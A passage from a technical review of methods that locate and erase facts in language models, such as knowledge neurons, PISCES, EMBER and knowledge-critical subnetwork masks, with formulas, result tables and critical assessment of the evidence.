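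Some researchers still use edits to locate knowledge, and now include comparisons of this kind. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) made MEMIT edits to Gemma-2-2B and recorded which features became active or inactive. Features are units that a separate network extracts from the model's MLP layers. They then changed these features in the unedited model and compared the effect with that of changing the same number of features chosen for their influence on the answer. Over 24 edits, the features that had become active raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, against 5.90 for the comparison set. The features that had become inactive lowered the old answer's logit by 42.4, hardly more than the comparison set's 41.3, and they did worse than the comparison set once Friedman and Song filtered out small changes. The edits therefore helped to find features that promote the new answer, but not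 the features behind the old answer, which are the ones that matter for unlearning.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, looked for facts in the weights instead of the activations, but only facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning. As the model processed a prompt, they used the original weights at some tokens and the fine-tuned weights at the others. If the model still produced the new fact, the fine-tuned weights at those tokens were enough to retrieve it. Restoring a hidden state, by contrast, overwrites everything that earlier layers put there, so one can't tell whether a component retrieves a fact or only passes it on.

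They fine-tuned four models, with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 1,000 invented film facts, each in about ten different wordings. A typical test prompt was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most probable next tokens. The results depended on where they used the fine-tuned weights:

- At the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, the model did nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned one.
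- At every token except those, it did about as badly as the original model.
- At only the name or only the last token, it sometimes did well, depending on the model and the wording.

Nief and colleagues conclude that models retrieve the co-star by two routes. In enrichment, the model adds information about the co-star while it processes the actor's name, much as Meng and colleagues proposed. In recall, the model retrieves the co-star at the last token, even when the weights that processed the name had never learned the fact. The localised factual association hypothesis does not include recall, because under it attention only copies information to the end of the prompt. Recall was stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

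To find which weights recall depends on, Nief and colleagues had to separate knowledge of a fact from practice with the type of question. A model trained only on "A starred with B" usually can't complete "B starred with". They therefore compared a model that had seen one order, and so knew the format but not the tested fact, with a second model that had seen both. They then copied weights from the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the performance came back when they copied only the MLP layers and the attention output matrices (which write attention's results into the hidden state) in the last quarter of the network. ROME and MEMIT usually edit much earlier layers.

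The same two positions mattered when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films, although each route on its own was weaker. They did not test whether changing the weights they found would remove a fact. Their swaps also act only at chosen tokens, whereas a permanent change would act at every token. The method needs a copy of the model from before it learned the fact, so it is hard to apply to facts from pretraining, such as the location of the Space Needle.

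## Knowledge neurons and features: locating facts in smaller units

Causal tracing and the editors built on it work with whole layers or weight matrices, each of which is used for a great many facts. A smaller unit might isolate a single fact, such as the Space Needle's location. In the key-value view of MLP layers, the obvious candidate is the single neuron, which has its own key vector and value vector.

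A year before ROME, Dai, Dong and colleagues searched for the few neurons behind each fact (*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, 2021). They used BERT, an older model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

### Scoring neurons with integrated gradients

Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let $P(w)$ be the probability of "Dublin" when one neuron's activation at the blank is set to $w$, and let $\bar{w}$ be its normal activation. The neuron's attribution score is

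$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

This technique, integrated gradients, raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the gradient along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. The gradient at the normal activation alone could be misleading, because if the model already gives "Dublin" a probability near 100%, a small change to the neuron makes little difference, even if the model would no longer answer "Dublin" without it. Since only one neuron varies in this formula, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$. If "Dublin" has a probability of 60% normally and 52% with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.08.

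A high-scoring neuron might serve grammar or word choice instead of the fact, so Dai and colleagues compared different phrasings:

1. They wrote several prompts for each fact, about nine on average.
2. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. They then kept only neurons shared by most of the prompts. The required share started at 70%, and they adjusted it for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons.

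This left 4.13 neurons per fact. The adjustment largely determined that number, so it is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

### What the neurons do

Across 34 relations, switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose the most active neurons, both changes were under 2%. The 29% is a relative change, so the probability of "Dublin" would fall from 60% to about 43%, and it would often remain the top answer. This drop is also weak evidence for the method, because the score selects neurons whose removal lowers that probability.

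Text from the web provides a more independent test. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences that called Dublin the capital, and much less to one that called it Ireland's "most iconic destination", although the missing word was "Dublin" in every case. But some knowledge neurons are probably tied to a relation rather than to a single fact, since two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

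Dai and colleagues also used the neurons to edit facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' value vectors and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they set the value vectors of its 20 most common neurons to zero. Doing this for birthplaces raised the model's perplexity (which is higher when the right answers get lower probability) by 106.6% on birthplaces and by only 1.1% on other relations. However, the birthplace perplexity was already 1,450, so BERT gave the right answers very low probability even before the edit. For citizenship, perplexity started at 28 and rose by 36.7%.

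Most knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas causal tracing picked out middle layers in GPT-2 XL. Besides using a different model, Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where the model produces its answer, and not at the subject.

### Knowledge, or patterns of words?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that horses" would be wrong, and searched BERT for neurons behind the choice of "this", "that", "these" or "those". The same neuron turned up for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". These grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons and about as localised.

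Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less probable. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is not plural but tends to occur with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words occur together, not a rule of grammar. They argue that MLP neurons in general store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

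Their other evidence is that the neurons rarely determine the model's output. Switching off the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. ROME succeeded far more often, but its edits also depended on wording. After an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

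Finding grammar neurons does not by itself show that the fact neurons hold no facts, since a model could use the same kind of unit for both. The low success rates are a more serious problem. Whether or not a pattern of words counts as knowledge, removing a fact requires the model to lose it under every phrasing, and changing a handful of neurons did not achieve that.

### Why one neuron serves many purposes

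A network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "is about Greece") than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. This is called superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three features as the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The features interfere with each other, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together. All three directions use the first neuron, so switching it off removes the first feature completely and distorts the other two.

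A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Superposition therefore makes it hard to delete a fact by removing neurons, because the fact may be spread over many neurons, and each of those may also be needed for something else. One can choose the neurons more carefully and turn them down instead of removing them, or use a unit other than the neuron.

### NeuMuter: a learned mask over neurons

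Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, took the first approach with a method called NeuMuter. It gives every MLP neuron a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, so that a layer's output becomes $\sum_i m_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $v_i$ its value vector. The model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the mask to minimise

$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{neighbour}} + \eta R$$

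The first term is the same as in gradient ascent, but it changes only the mask. $R$ penalises the number of masked neurons. $L_{\text{neighbour}}$ keeps predictions unchanged on altered copies of the text, which BERT produces by replacing the words one at a time. The copies retain the grammar and general subject but lose the specific content, so this term protects neurons the model needs for language in general. NeuMuter therefore needs no retain set. After training, it keeps the lowest mask values as scaling factors and resets the others to 1.

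Hou and colleagues tested it on 200-token passages that the GPT-Neo models had memorised from their training data, usually unlearning 32 at a time. They ran every method until the passages were no more predictable or extractable than unseen text on average, then compared how much each method had damaged the model. The table gives perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better.

| Method | GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
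|---|---|---|
| NeuMuter | 39.2 | 16.5 |
| Deliberate Imagination | 39.9 | 16.9 |
| Integrated gradients, neurons switched off | 200.9 | 341.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 638.2 | 5,231,639 |

NeuMuter did far less damage than switching off neurons chosen by integrated gradients. But Deliberate Imagination, which fine-tunes all the weights to make the memorised tokens less probable, did almost as well without locating anything. Hou and colleagues report that NeuMuter's forget quality on TOFU came close to that of a retrained model.

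They conclude that memorised data sits in about 1% of MLP neurons, but the experiment shows only that turning down about 1% of the neurons is enough to stop the recitation. The penalty $R$ also pushes the mask towards a small set, whether or not other neurons hold the same text.

The mask can also select neurons that have little effect on memorisation. The masks selected more neurons in early layers, yet in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, applying only the first ten layers of the mask reduced memorisation accuracy (the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly) by 2.26%, while masking later layers reduced it by 55.03%.

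NeuMuter leaves the original weights in place behind the mask, so anyone who can remove the mask can recover the memorised text. Building the scaling factors into the value vectors would make recovery harder, but a vector scaled by 0.2 still points in the same direction. The method in the next section masks individual weights in GPT-2 instead of whole neurons.

### PISCES: removing features from value vectors

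*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that edits features instead of whole neurons. It splits each neuron's value vector into features and changes only those that belong to an unwanted concept, such as Harry Potter. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) also argues that features are a better unit of analysis than neurons.

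PISCES gets its features from sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the outputs of MLP layers. Those outputs are weighted sums of value vectors, so the same autoencoder can be applied to the value vectors themselves. It approximates each one as

$$v_i \approx \sum_f m_f^i\, w_f$$

where $w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $m_f^i$ is how much of it neuron $i$ contains. The procedure then has three steps:

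1. Find the concept's features by converting each $w_f$ into the vocabulary words it promotes or suppresses. For the culture of Greece, Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept a feature whose top words were forms of "Greek" and "Greece", and rejected one that mixed "Greece" with "Italians" and "Egyptians". A person makes the final selection.
2. For each chosen feature, find the neurons that contain a lot of it, meaning at least a fraction $\tau$ of the largest amount $\hat{m}_f$ in any neuron.
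3. In those neurons, replace $m_f^i$ with $-\mu\hat{m}_f$, rebuild the value vector and write it into the model.

Suppose a value vector is $3w_{\text{Potter}} + 2w_{\text{owls}}$. Switching off the neuron would remove both parts, while deleting only the first would leave $2w_{\text{owls}}$. PISCES goes further and makes the Potter coefficient negative, so the edited neuron pushes against the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values of $\mu$ from 4 to 50. If 3 is the largest Potter coefficient in any neuron, the smallest value of $\mu$ gives $-12w_{\text{Potter}} + 2w_{\text{owls}}$.

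The experiments covered eleven concepts, erased one at a time from two models, with 50 open-ended questions about each. The relearning test fine-tuned the edited models on text about the erased concept, after filtering out sentences that might contain the answers. ELM, one of the methods compared, trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. All figures are percentages of the original model's score.

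| Model | Method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
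| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report gains of up to 31% in specificity and up to 38% in robustness, which are roughly the gaps between PISCES and ELM in percentage points. On Llama, RMU scored within a point of PISCES on the first three measures, well inside the margin of error. The two differed clearly in relearning, where RMU returned to 93.2% and PISCES to 65.4%.

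Even 65.4% means much of the knowledge was still in the weights. The results also varied by concept. In Gemma, accuracy on golf dropped to 3.8% of its original level but returned to 76.9% after relearning, while accuracy on Harry Potter rose from 4.5% to only 31.8%. For uranium, unlearning only reduced accuracy to 36.8%, before any relearning. The features found for it were about nuclear matters in general, and PISCES can only remove what the autoencoder has separated out.

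An edited model may also produce a confident wrong answer. After the Harry Potter edit, Gemma gave the name of Draco Malfoy's father as Lionel instead of Lucius.

### Multiple choice and token embeddings

How far PISCES reduces accuracy on a target concept depends on the type of question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, is therefore too generous in saying that accuracy falls to near-chance levels. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, a follow-up from the same group, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) left PISCES out of their main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions, and they describe it as aimed at suppressing open-ended output. Other methods show a similar gap. CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress a concept's features, cut Llama's accuracy to 4.8% on open-ended questions but only to 36.9% on multiple choice, where guessing gives 25%.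 This suggests that a model can still pick the correct answer from a list when it fails to produce that answer in open-ended output.

Suslik and colleagues suspected that some of the remaining knowledge was in the token embeddings, which the other methods don't change. Their addition, EMBER, splits these embeddings into features shared by small groups of tokens, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand". It then subtracts the features tied to the concept from the embeddings of at most 174 tokens. They tested it on 18 concepts. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy after relearning, in percent.

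| Method | Gemma 2 2B | With EMBER | Llama 3.1 8B | With EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56 | 47 | 70 | 47 |
| CRISP | 55 | 42 | 76 | 52 |

Before relearning, RMU had reduced Llama's accuracy to the level of guessing, at 22.8% alone and 22.2% with EMBER, yet one model recovered far more than the other. The best result on Llama came from combining EMBER with feature-based edits to the MLP weights. Relearning then raised accuracy on the forgotten topic only from 29% to 35%, although accuracy on similar topics had dropped from 92.4% to 76.4%.

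Suslik and colleagues take this as evidence that embeddings hold part of the knowledge. The edit may instead make words like "Hogwarts" harder for the model to recognise, so that it must relearn them before it can use facts still stored in later layers. EMBER also edits only English tokens, so it may not block access to the same concept in another language.

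## Knowledge-critical subnetworks: removing facts by switching off weights

Because of superposition, switching off a whole neuron tends to damage more than the chosen fact. Individual weights are much smaller units: the 12-layer GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons but about 85 million weights in its attention and MLP layers. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) searched for individual weights whose removal makes a model lose a chosen set of facts and little else. They call such a set of weights a knowledge-critical subnetwork, and hypothesize that a model encodes any fact it expresses in a limited subset of its weights.

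Frankle and Carbin (2019) drew attention to sparse subnetworks with their lottery ticket hypothesis, showing that some could match the test accuracy of the whole network. Bayazit and colleagues instead remove a subnetwork and study what the rest of the network can no longer do.

### A learned mask over frozen weights

In GPT-2 small, the search covers about 42 million weights, far too many to test every subset. Bayazit and colleagues therefore find the mask by gradient descent, although a mask entry is either 0 or 1 and gradient descent needs quantities that can change gradually. The method works as follows:

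1. The model's weights $\theta$ stay frozen, and each of them gets a trainable number $l_i$.
2. Random noise and a sigmoid function $\sigma$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turn $l_i$ into a score $s_i$.
3. If the score is above 0.5, the weight belongs to the subnetwork ($m_i = 1$). Otherwise it does not ($m_i = 0$).
4. The remaining model runs with the weights $(1-m)\odot\theta$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so every selected weight becomes zero. Training then adjusts the numbers $l_i$ according to how this model behaves.

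The formula for the score is

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a constant. With this kind of noise, the score exceeds 0.5 with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, so the search can try a weight both inside and outside the subnetwork. Every weight starts with $\sigma(l_i) = 0.45$.

A small change in the score usually leaves $m_i$ as it was. The true gradient of the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, and training would have nothing to follow. The straight-through estimator gets around this by writing the mask as

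$$m_i = \big[\mathbb{1}(s_i > 0.5) - s_i\big]_{\text{detach}} + s_i$$

where $\mathbb{1}(s_i > 0.5)$ is 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. "Detach" means that the gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant. If $s_i = 0.7$, the bracket is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, and adding 0.7 gives exactly 1. The model therefore runs with the weight fully removed, while the gradient is the one it would have if $m_i$ rose and fell with $s_i$.

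### Four training objectives

Write $\tilde m = 1 - m$, so that $f(x, \tilde m \odot \theta)$ is the remaining model's prediction for the prompt $x$. The suppression loss applies to the target facts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,f(x, \tilde m \odot \theta)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which for GPT-2 is about 0.002%. The loss pushes the model's prediction for the missing word towards this uniform distribution. It can't fall below zero, unlike the loss used in gradient ascent. It also doesn't need a replacement answer, which ROME requires.

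A second loss keeps the remaining model's predictions close to those of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x, \theta)\,\|\,f(x, \tilde m \odot \theta)\big)$$

Bayazit and colleagues use it twice, once on other facts and once on ordinary text from Wikipedia. The last loss keeps the subnetwork small by penalising the expected share of weights in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_i \sigma(l_i)$$

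Training minimises the weighted sum

$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain-facts}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain-text}} + \lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

with $\lambda_1 = 1.5$ and $\lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 1$. The sparsity weight $\lambda_4$ starts at 2 and rises to 3 in the second half of training.

### Results in GPT-2 small

Bayazit and colleagues built seven sets of target facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Each set centred on one concept and contained 11 to 19 facts of the form "A region is a location". They built three larger sets from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge such as "A fruit can be eaten". Every answer was a single token, and for each fact they chose the wording that the model completed best.

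The table shows how much perplexity rose after removal, averaged over three random seeds. The baseline removed the same share of weights or neurons at random from each part of the model.

| Facts | Removed | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Perplexity before removal | | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| | Weights chosen by mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
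| | Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| | Neurons chosen by mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| | Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| ConceptNet | Perplexity before removal | | 429.0 | 172.3 | 37.7 |
| | Weights chosen by mask | 0.9% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| | Random weights | 0.9% | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |
| | Neurons chosen by mask | 5.1% | +22,422.0 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
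| | Random neurons | 5.1% | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

On WordNet, the masks removed about 600,000 weights, equal in number to a quarter of the entries in one matrix of the kind ROME rewrites. Removing them damaged the model's recall of the target facts far more than removing random weights did, and barely changed its performance on other facts and ordinary text.

But GPT-2 small predicted the target facts poorly even before removal. A perplexity of 162 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% for the right word, which ranked about 45th on average. Removal cut that probability to roughly a third of its original value and pushed the word down by another 321 places. So the masks mostly made weak associations weaker, which isn't forgetting in the sense of a model that used to answer "Seattle" and no longer can.

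The rise also varied widely across the seven WordNet sets, from 62.3 for facts about buildings to 2,216.9 for facts about magnitude. Without the magnitude set, the average would be about 320.

The evidence that other knowledge survived is also incomplete, because none of the facts in that test shared a subject or object with any target fact. A mask that suppresses "A district is a region" could have damaged everything else the model knows about districts without affecting the score. CounterFact's neighbourhood test is designed to catch this kind of damage, but this evaluation has no equivalent. Where possible, Bayazit and colleagues also took each mask from a stage of training when the side effects were small, which may make the results look slightly better.

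Removing neurons was less selective than removing individual weights. For WordNet, it harmed the model's knowledge of other facts more than removing random neurons did (22.2 against 8.3), although it harmed the modeling of ordinary text less. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that superposition is the reason, and note that individual weights may also serve several purposes, though fewer than a neuron does.

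### What each objective contributes

Bayazit and colleagues also tested the method on three sets of facts, leaving out one objective at a time. Without the suppression loss, perplexity on the target facts fell slightly. Without the loss on ordinary text, perplexity on that text rose by 25.9, compared with 0.5 for the full method.

The most informative experiment left out the loss on other facts. Perplexity then rose by 21,141 on the target facts and by 1,698 on the other facts, but by only 0.2 on ordinary text. The mask had suppressed almost any fact stated in this form, and a check on Wikipedia text would not have revealed this. The method protects what its training data cover, so the lack of a test on neighbouring facts is more of a concern.

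### Paraphrases and larger models

Bayazit and colleagues tested three of the WordNet masks on 20 new wordings. Perplexity on the target facts rose by between 492 and 916, while on other facts it rose only slightly or fell. They conclude that the suppression carries over to paraphrases. However, the original model's perplexity on these wordings already averaged 3,231, so the rise was only about a fifth, whereas with the training wording perplexity more than tripled. Because the original model barely expressed the facts in the new wordings, this test gives little evidence about whether the masks removed them.

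They also trained masks for the same three sets of facts in larger versions of GPT-2. The first perplexity column shows perplexity before the facts were removed, and the others show how much it rose afterward.

| Model | Weights removed | Target facts before | Target facts | Target facts, random removal | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.2% | 168.3 | +379.1 | +24.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
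| GPT-2 medium | 3.6% | 97.0 | +255.6 | +32.1 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.8% | 101.1 | +5,779.9 | +6.8 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.7% | 75.4 | +536.5 | +1.6 | +3.2 | 0.0 |

The method worked on average at every model size, but individual runs varied widely. In GPT-2 medium, one of the two masks for facts about communication failed, lowering perplexity by 2.5, while the other raised it by 282.3. In GPT-2 large, the two masks for facts about representation raised perplexity by 3,042 and 23,685.

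GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the largest model tested, and in every model the search covered only the upper half of the layers. When Bayazit and colleagues extended the search to all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, it did more damage to other facts (a rise of 11.8) and rarely produced a mask that met their criteria. They take this as a sign that lower layers do basic processing that all knowledge depends on. In GPT-2 XL, searching only the upper half excluded layers 15 to 18, where causal tracing peaked and ROME makes its edits.

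### Different masks for the same facts

Bayazit and colleagues trained three masks for the same facts in GPT-2 small, changing only the random seed. Only 3.7% of the weights that appeared in any of the masks appeared in all three. If a mask showed where the model stores those facts, the three should have overlapped much more.

This is still far more than the 0.005% or so that three random selections of this size would share if every weight were equally likely to be chosen. But masks for three different sets of facts, trained with the same seed, shared almost as much (3.56%), so the weights that the masks have in common don't seem to be specific to the facts.

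Bayazit and colleagues then combined the three masks in different ways:

| Weights removed | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask (average) | 1.2% | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| In any of the three masks | 3.1% | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
| In at least two masks | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| In all three masks | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |

Removing every weight in any of the three masks made the suppression about five times as strong (six in the paper's text, but 5.2 by its figures). It also did much more damage elsewhere, about as much as removing the same number of random weights. Removing only the weights common to all three masks had almost no effect on the target facts. So the suppression comes mainly from weights that differ between masks.

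The results fit better with each fact being spread across many weights than with the model storing complete copies of it in several places. If many weights each contribute a little to the answer, removing more of them takes away more of it. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes separate sets of neurons that hold the same fact, where at least one set must be active for the model to get the fact right. If the masks had found complete copies like these, removing one should have changed little, but each mask suppressed the facts by itself.

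The other explanation is that there are many ways to break recall. To complete "A district is a", the model has to recognise the word "district", detect that a category should come next, combine the two and make "region" more probable. A mask could interfere with any of these steps and leave the association in place. Three masks that interfere with different steps would also suppress the facts more than one mask does. The search has a lot of freedom, with 42 million switches to set and at most 19 facts to suppress, and masks are flexible enough that some researchers train them as a substitute for fine-tuning.

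Masks can also restore answers that an edit replaced. Holmov and colleagues trained one mask to undo ROME edits and another to undo MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL. The MEMIT mask removed 4.5% of the weights in one edited layer and restored the model's preference for the original answer in 74% of the edits held out from training. Bayazit and colleagues had no comparable test on unseen facts, because they trained each mask on all the facts it had to suppress.

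Bayazit and colleagues tested whether their masks were arbitrary by removing a few more random weights. They reasoned that this would bring the facts back if a mask worked only through a fragile coincidence. The facts did not return, but perplexity on other facts and ordinary text rose when they removed more weights, and at first also when they put some back. They suggest that the masks had slightly overfitted to preserving other abilities. These results do not show whether a mask removes part of a stored fact or reliably blocks access to it.

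The masks removed different individual weights, but these were concentrated in the same parts of GPT-2 small, mainly the attention layers of the 7th and 12th blocks and a few attention heads within them. No mask removed a whole neuron. The concentration in attention layers differs from the MLP account behind ROME, but the search covered only the upper half of the model, where attention also matters in that account.

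### Necessary and sufficient subnetworks

A subnetwork is necessary for a fact if the model can't produce the fact without it, and sufficient if it can produce the fact alone. To test whether the same weights are both, Bayazit and colleagues trained masks to find weights that could produce the target facts with all the other masked weights set to zero. These subnetworks were even smaller, at 0.2% of the weights. Removing them from the full model raised perplexity by 154.0 on the target facts, but also by 83.5 on other facts. Weights that are sufficient for a fact are therefore not always the ones the full model specifically relies on for it.

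*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) also looks for sufficient subnetworks, in this case ones that predict the next word from the current word alone. It reports that about 10 million weights are enough, even in models with more than a billion parameters.

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen found several subnetworks within a single fine-tuned model that did about equally well on familiar kinds of examples but generalised very differently to new ones. Two masks that suppress the same dozen facts equally well could likewise have different effects on untested questions.

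### Fine-tuning after removal

If a mask removes knowledge, the model should still lack it after learning a new task. Bayazit and colleagues tested this with CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions. They identified 363 test questions that depended on particular ConceptNet facts, trained masks to remove those facts from GPT-2 small, and then fine-tuned the remaining model on the ordinary training questions.

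They compared three ways of fine-tuning. Head tuning freezes the model and trains only a new output layer for choosing an answer. LoRA also freezes the original weights but trains small matrices added to each layer. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including those the mask had set to zero. The table gives the intact model's accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points after each kind of removal.

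| Fine-tuning | Questions | Intact model | Weight mask | Neuron mask | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | All 1,221 | 38.33 | −6.80 | −4.22 | −1.61 |
| | 363 on removed facts | 37.19 | −14.42 | −6.61 | −3.21 |
| LoRA | All 1,221 | 48.64 | −2.74 | +1.89 | −2.33 |
| | 363 on removed facts | 48.67 | −3.95 | +1.28 | −1.75 |
| Full fine-tuning | All 1,221 | 42.33 | −5.14 | +2.17 | −0.24 |
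| | 363 on removed facts | 42.79 | −3.60 | +1.47 | +2.39 |

With head tuning, the weight mask reduced accuracy on the 363 questions to about 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and had a smaller effect on the full test. This is the clearest evidence that the model had lost something specific. But head tuning can't repair the layers below the output, so the result shows only that the knowledge was no longer available to a new output layer.

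Once other parts of the model could change, most of the loss disappeared. With LoRA, the drop on the 363 questions was only 1.2 points larger than on the whole test, a difference of about four questions. With full fine-tuning, the drop on those questions was smaller than on the whole test. Head tuning accounts for most of the average 7.3-point drop on the 363 questions that Bayazit and colleagues emphasise. After neuron removal, the models did slightly better than the intact one with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so they had recovered or relearned whatever they needed.

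Bayazit and colleagues also tested how specific the loss was by splitting the 363 questions into halves and training a mask for each. With head tuning, the first mask lowered accuracy by 15.11 points on its own half and 6.95 on the other, while the second lowered it by 9.93 and 7.28. With LoRA, the differences were about one point. None of these experiments is a full relearning test, because the models trained on general questions rather than on some of the forgotten facts.

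### Masks for single facts in newer models

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, adapted the method to four newer models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They masked neurons and attention heads instead of individual weights and removed one fact at a time. They used only facts that the models already answered reliably, which avoids the main weakness of the GPT-2 experiments.

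For each fact, Elhelo and colleagues trained a separate mask for every question format, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. Removing the components a mask selected had to suppress the fact in that format and leave it intact in the others. The mask also had to pass a test similar to causal tracing. After they replaced the subject with meaningless letters, restoring the selected components' normal activations had to bring back the right answer.

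Elhelo and colleagues found such masks in all four models. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removal lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% in the chosen format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the activations recovered between 69% and 102% of the accuracy lost when the subject was replaced. These results come from wordings they had kept out of training. Neuron masks were much more selective here than in GPT-2 small, perhaps because each mask had to remove only one fact.

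Masks for the same fact in different formats shared only about 5% of their neurons, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store a fact separately for different formats. But masks can also differ within a single format. When only the random seed changed in GPT-2 small, neuron masks for the same facts overlapped by 34% to 44%, and weight masks by only 3% to 4%. Attributing the 5% overlap to format would require knowing how much masks for a single format overlap in the models Elhelo and colleagues tested. They leave open how many different sets of components could serve for one fact, and suggest repeating the search while excluding the components already found.

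They also found evidence that doesn't depend on masks by following OLMo-3-7B through its training and checking when it learned each fact in each format. In 47.9% of the cases tested, the model could already give a fact in one format but not yet in another that it had begun to master. However, a format counted as mastered once the model could answer a quarter of the facts in it, so some of these delays may only mean the second format was harder.

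A fact that seems gone in one format may be easy to recover in another. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the components for a landmark's country lowered accuracy by between 20% and 72% when the model had to answer directly, but by only between 12% and 30% when it could reason step by step first.

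## Unlearning that trains only the located components

The masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained set the selected weights to zero. The second form of subnetwork unlearning keeps the selected weights and trains them to forget, while all the other weights stay frozen. If $m$ is the mask, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the weights in training, the model runs with

$$m \odot \theta + (1 - m) \odot \theta_0$$

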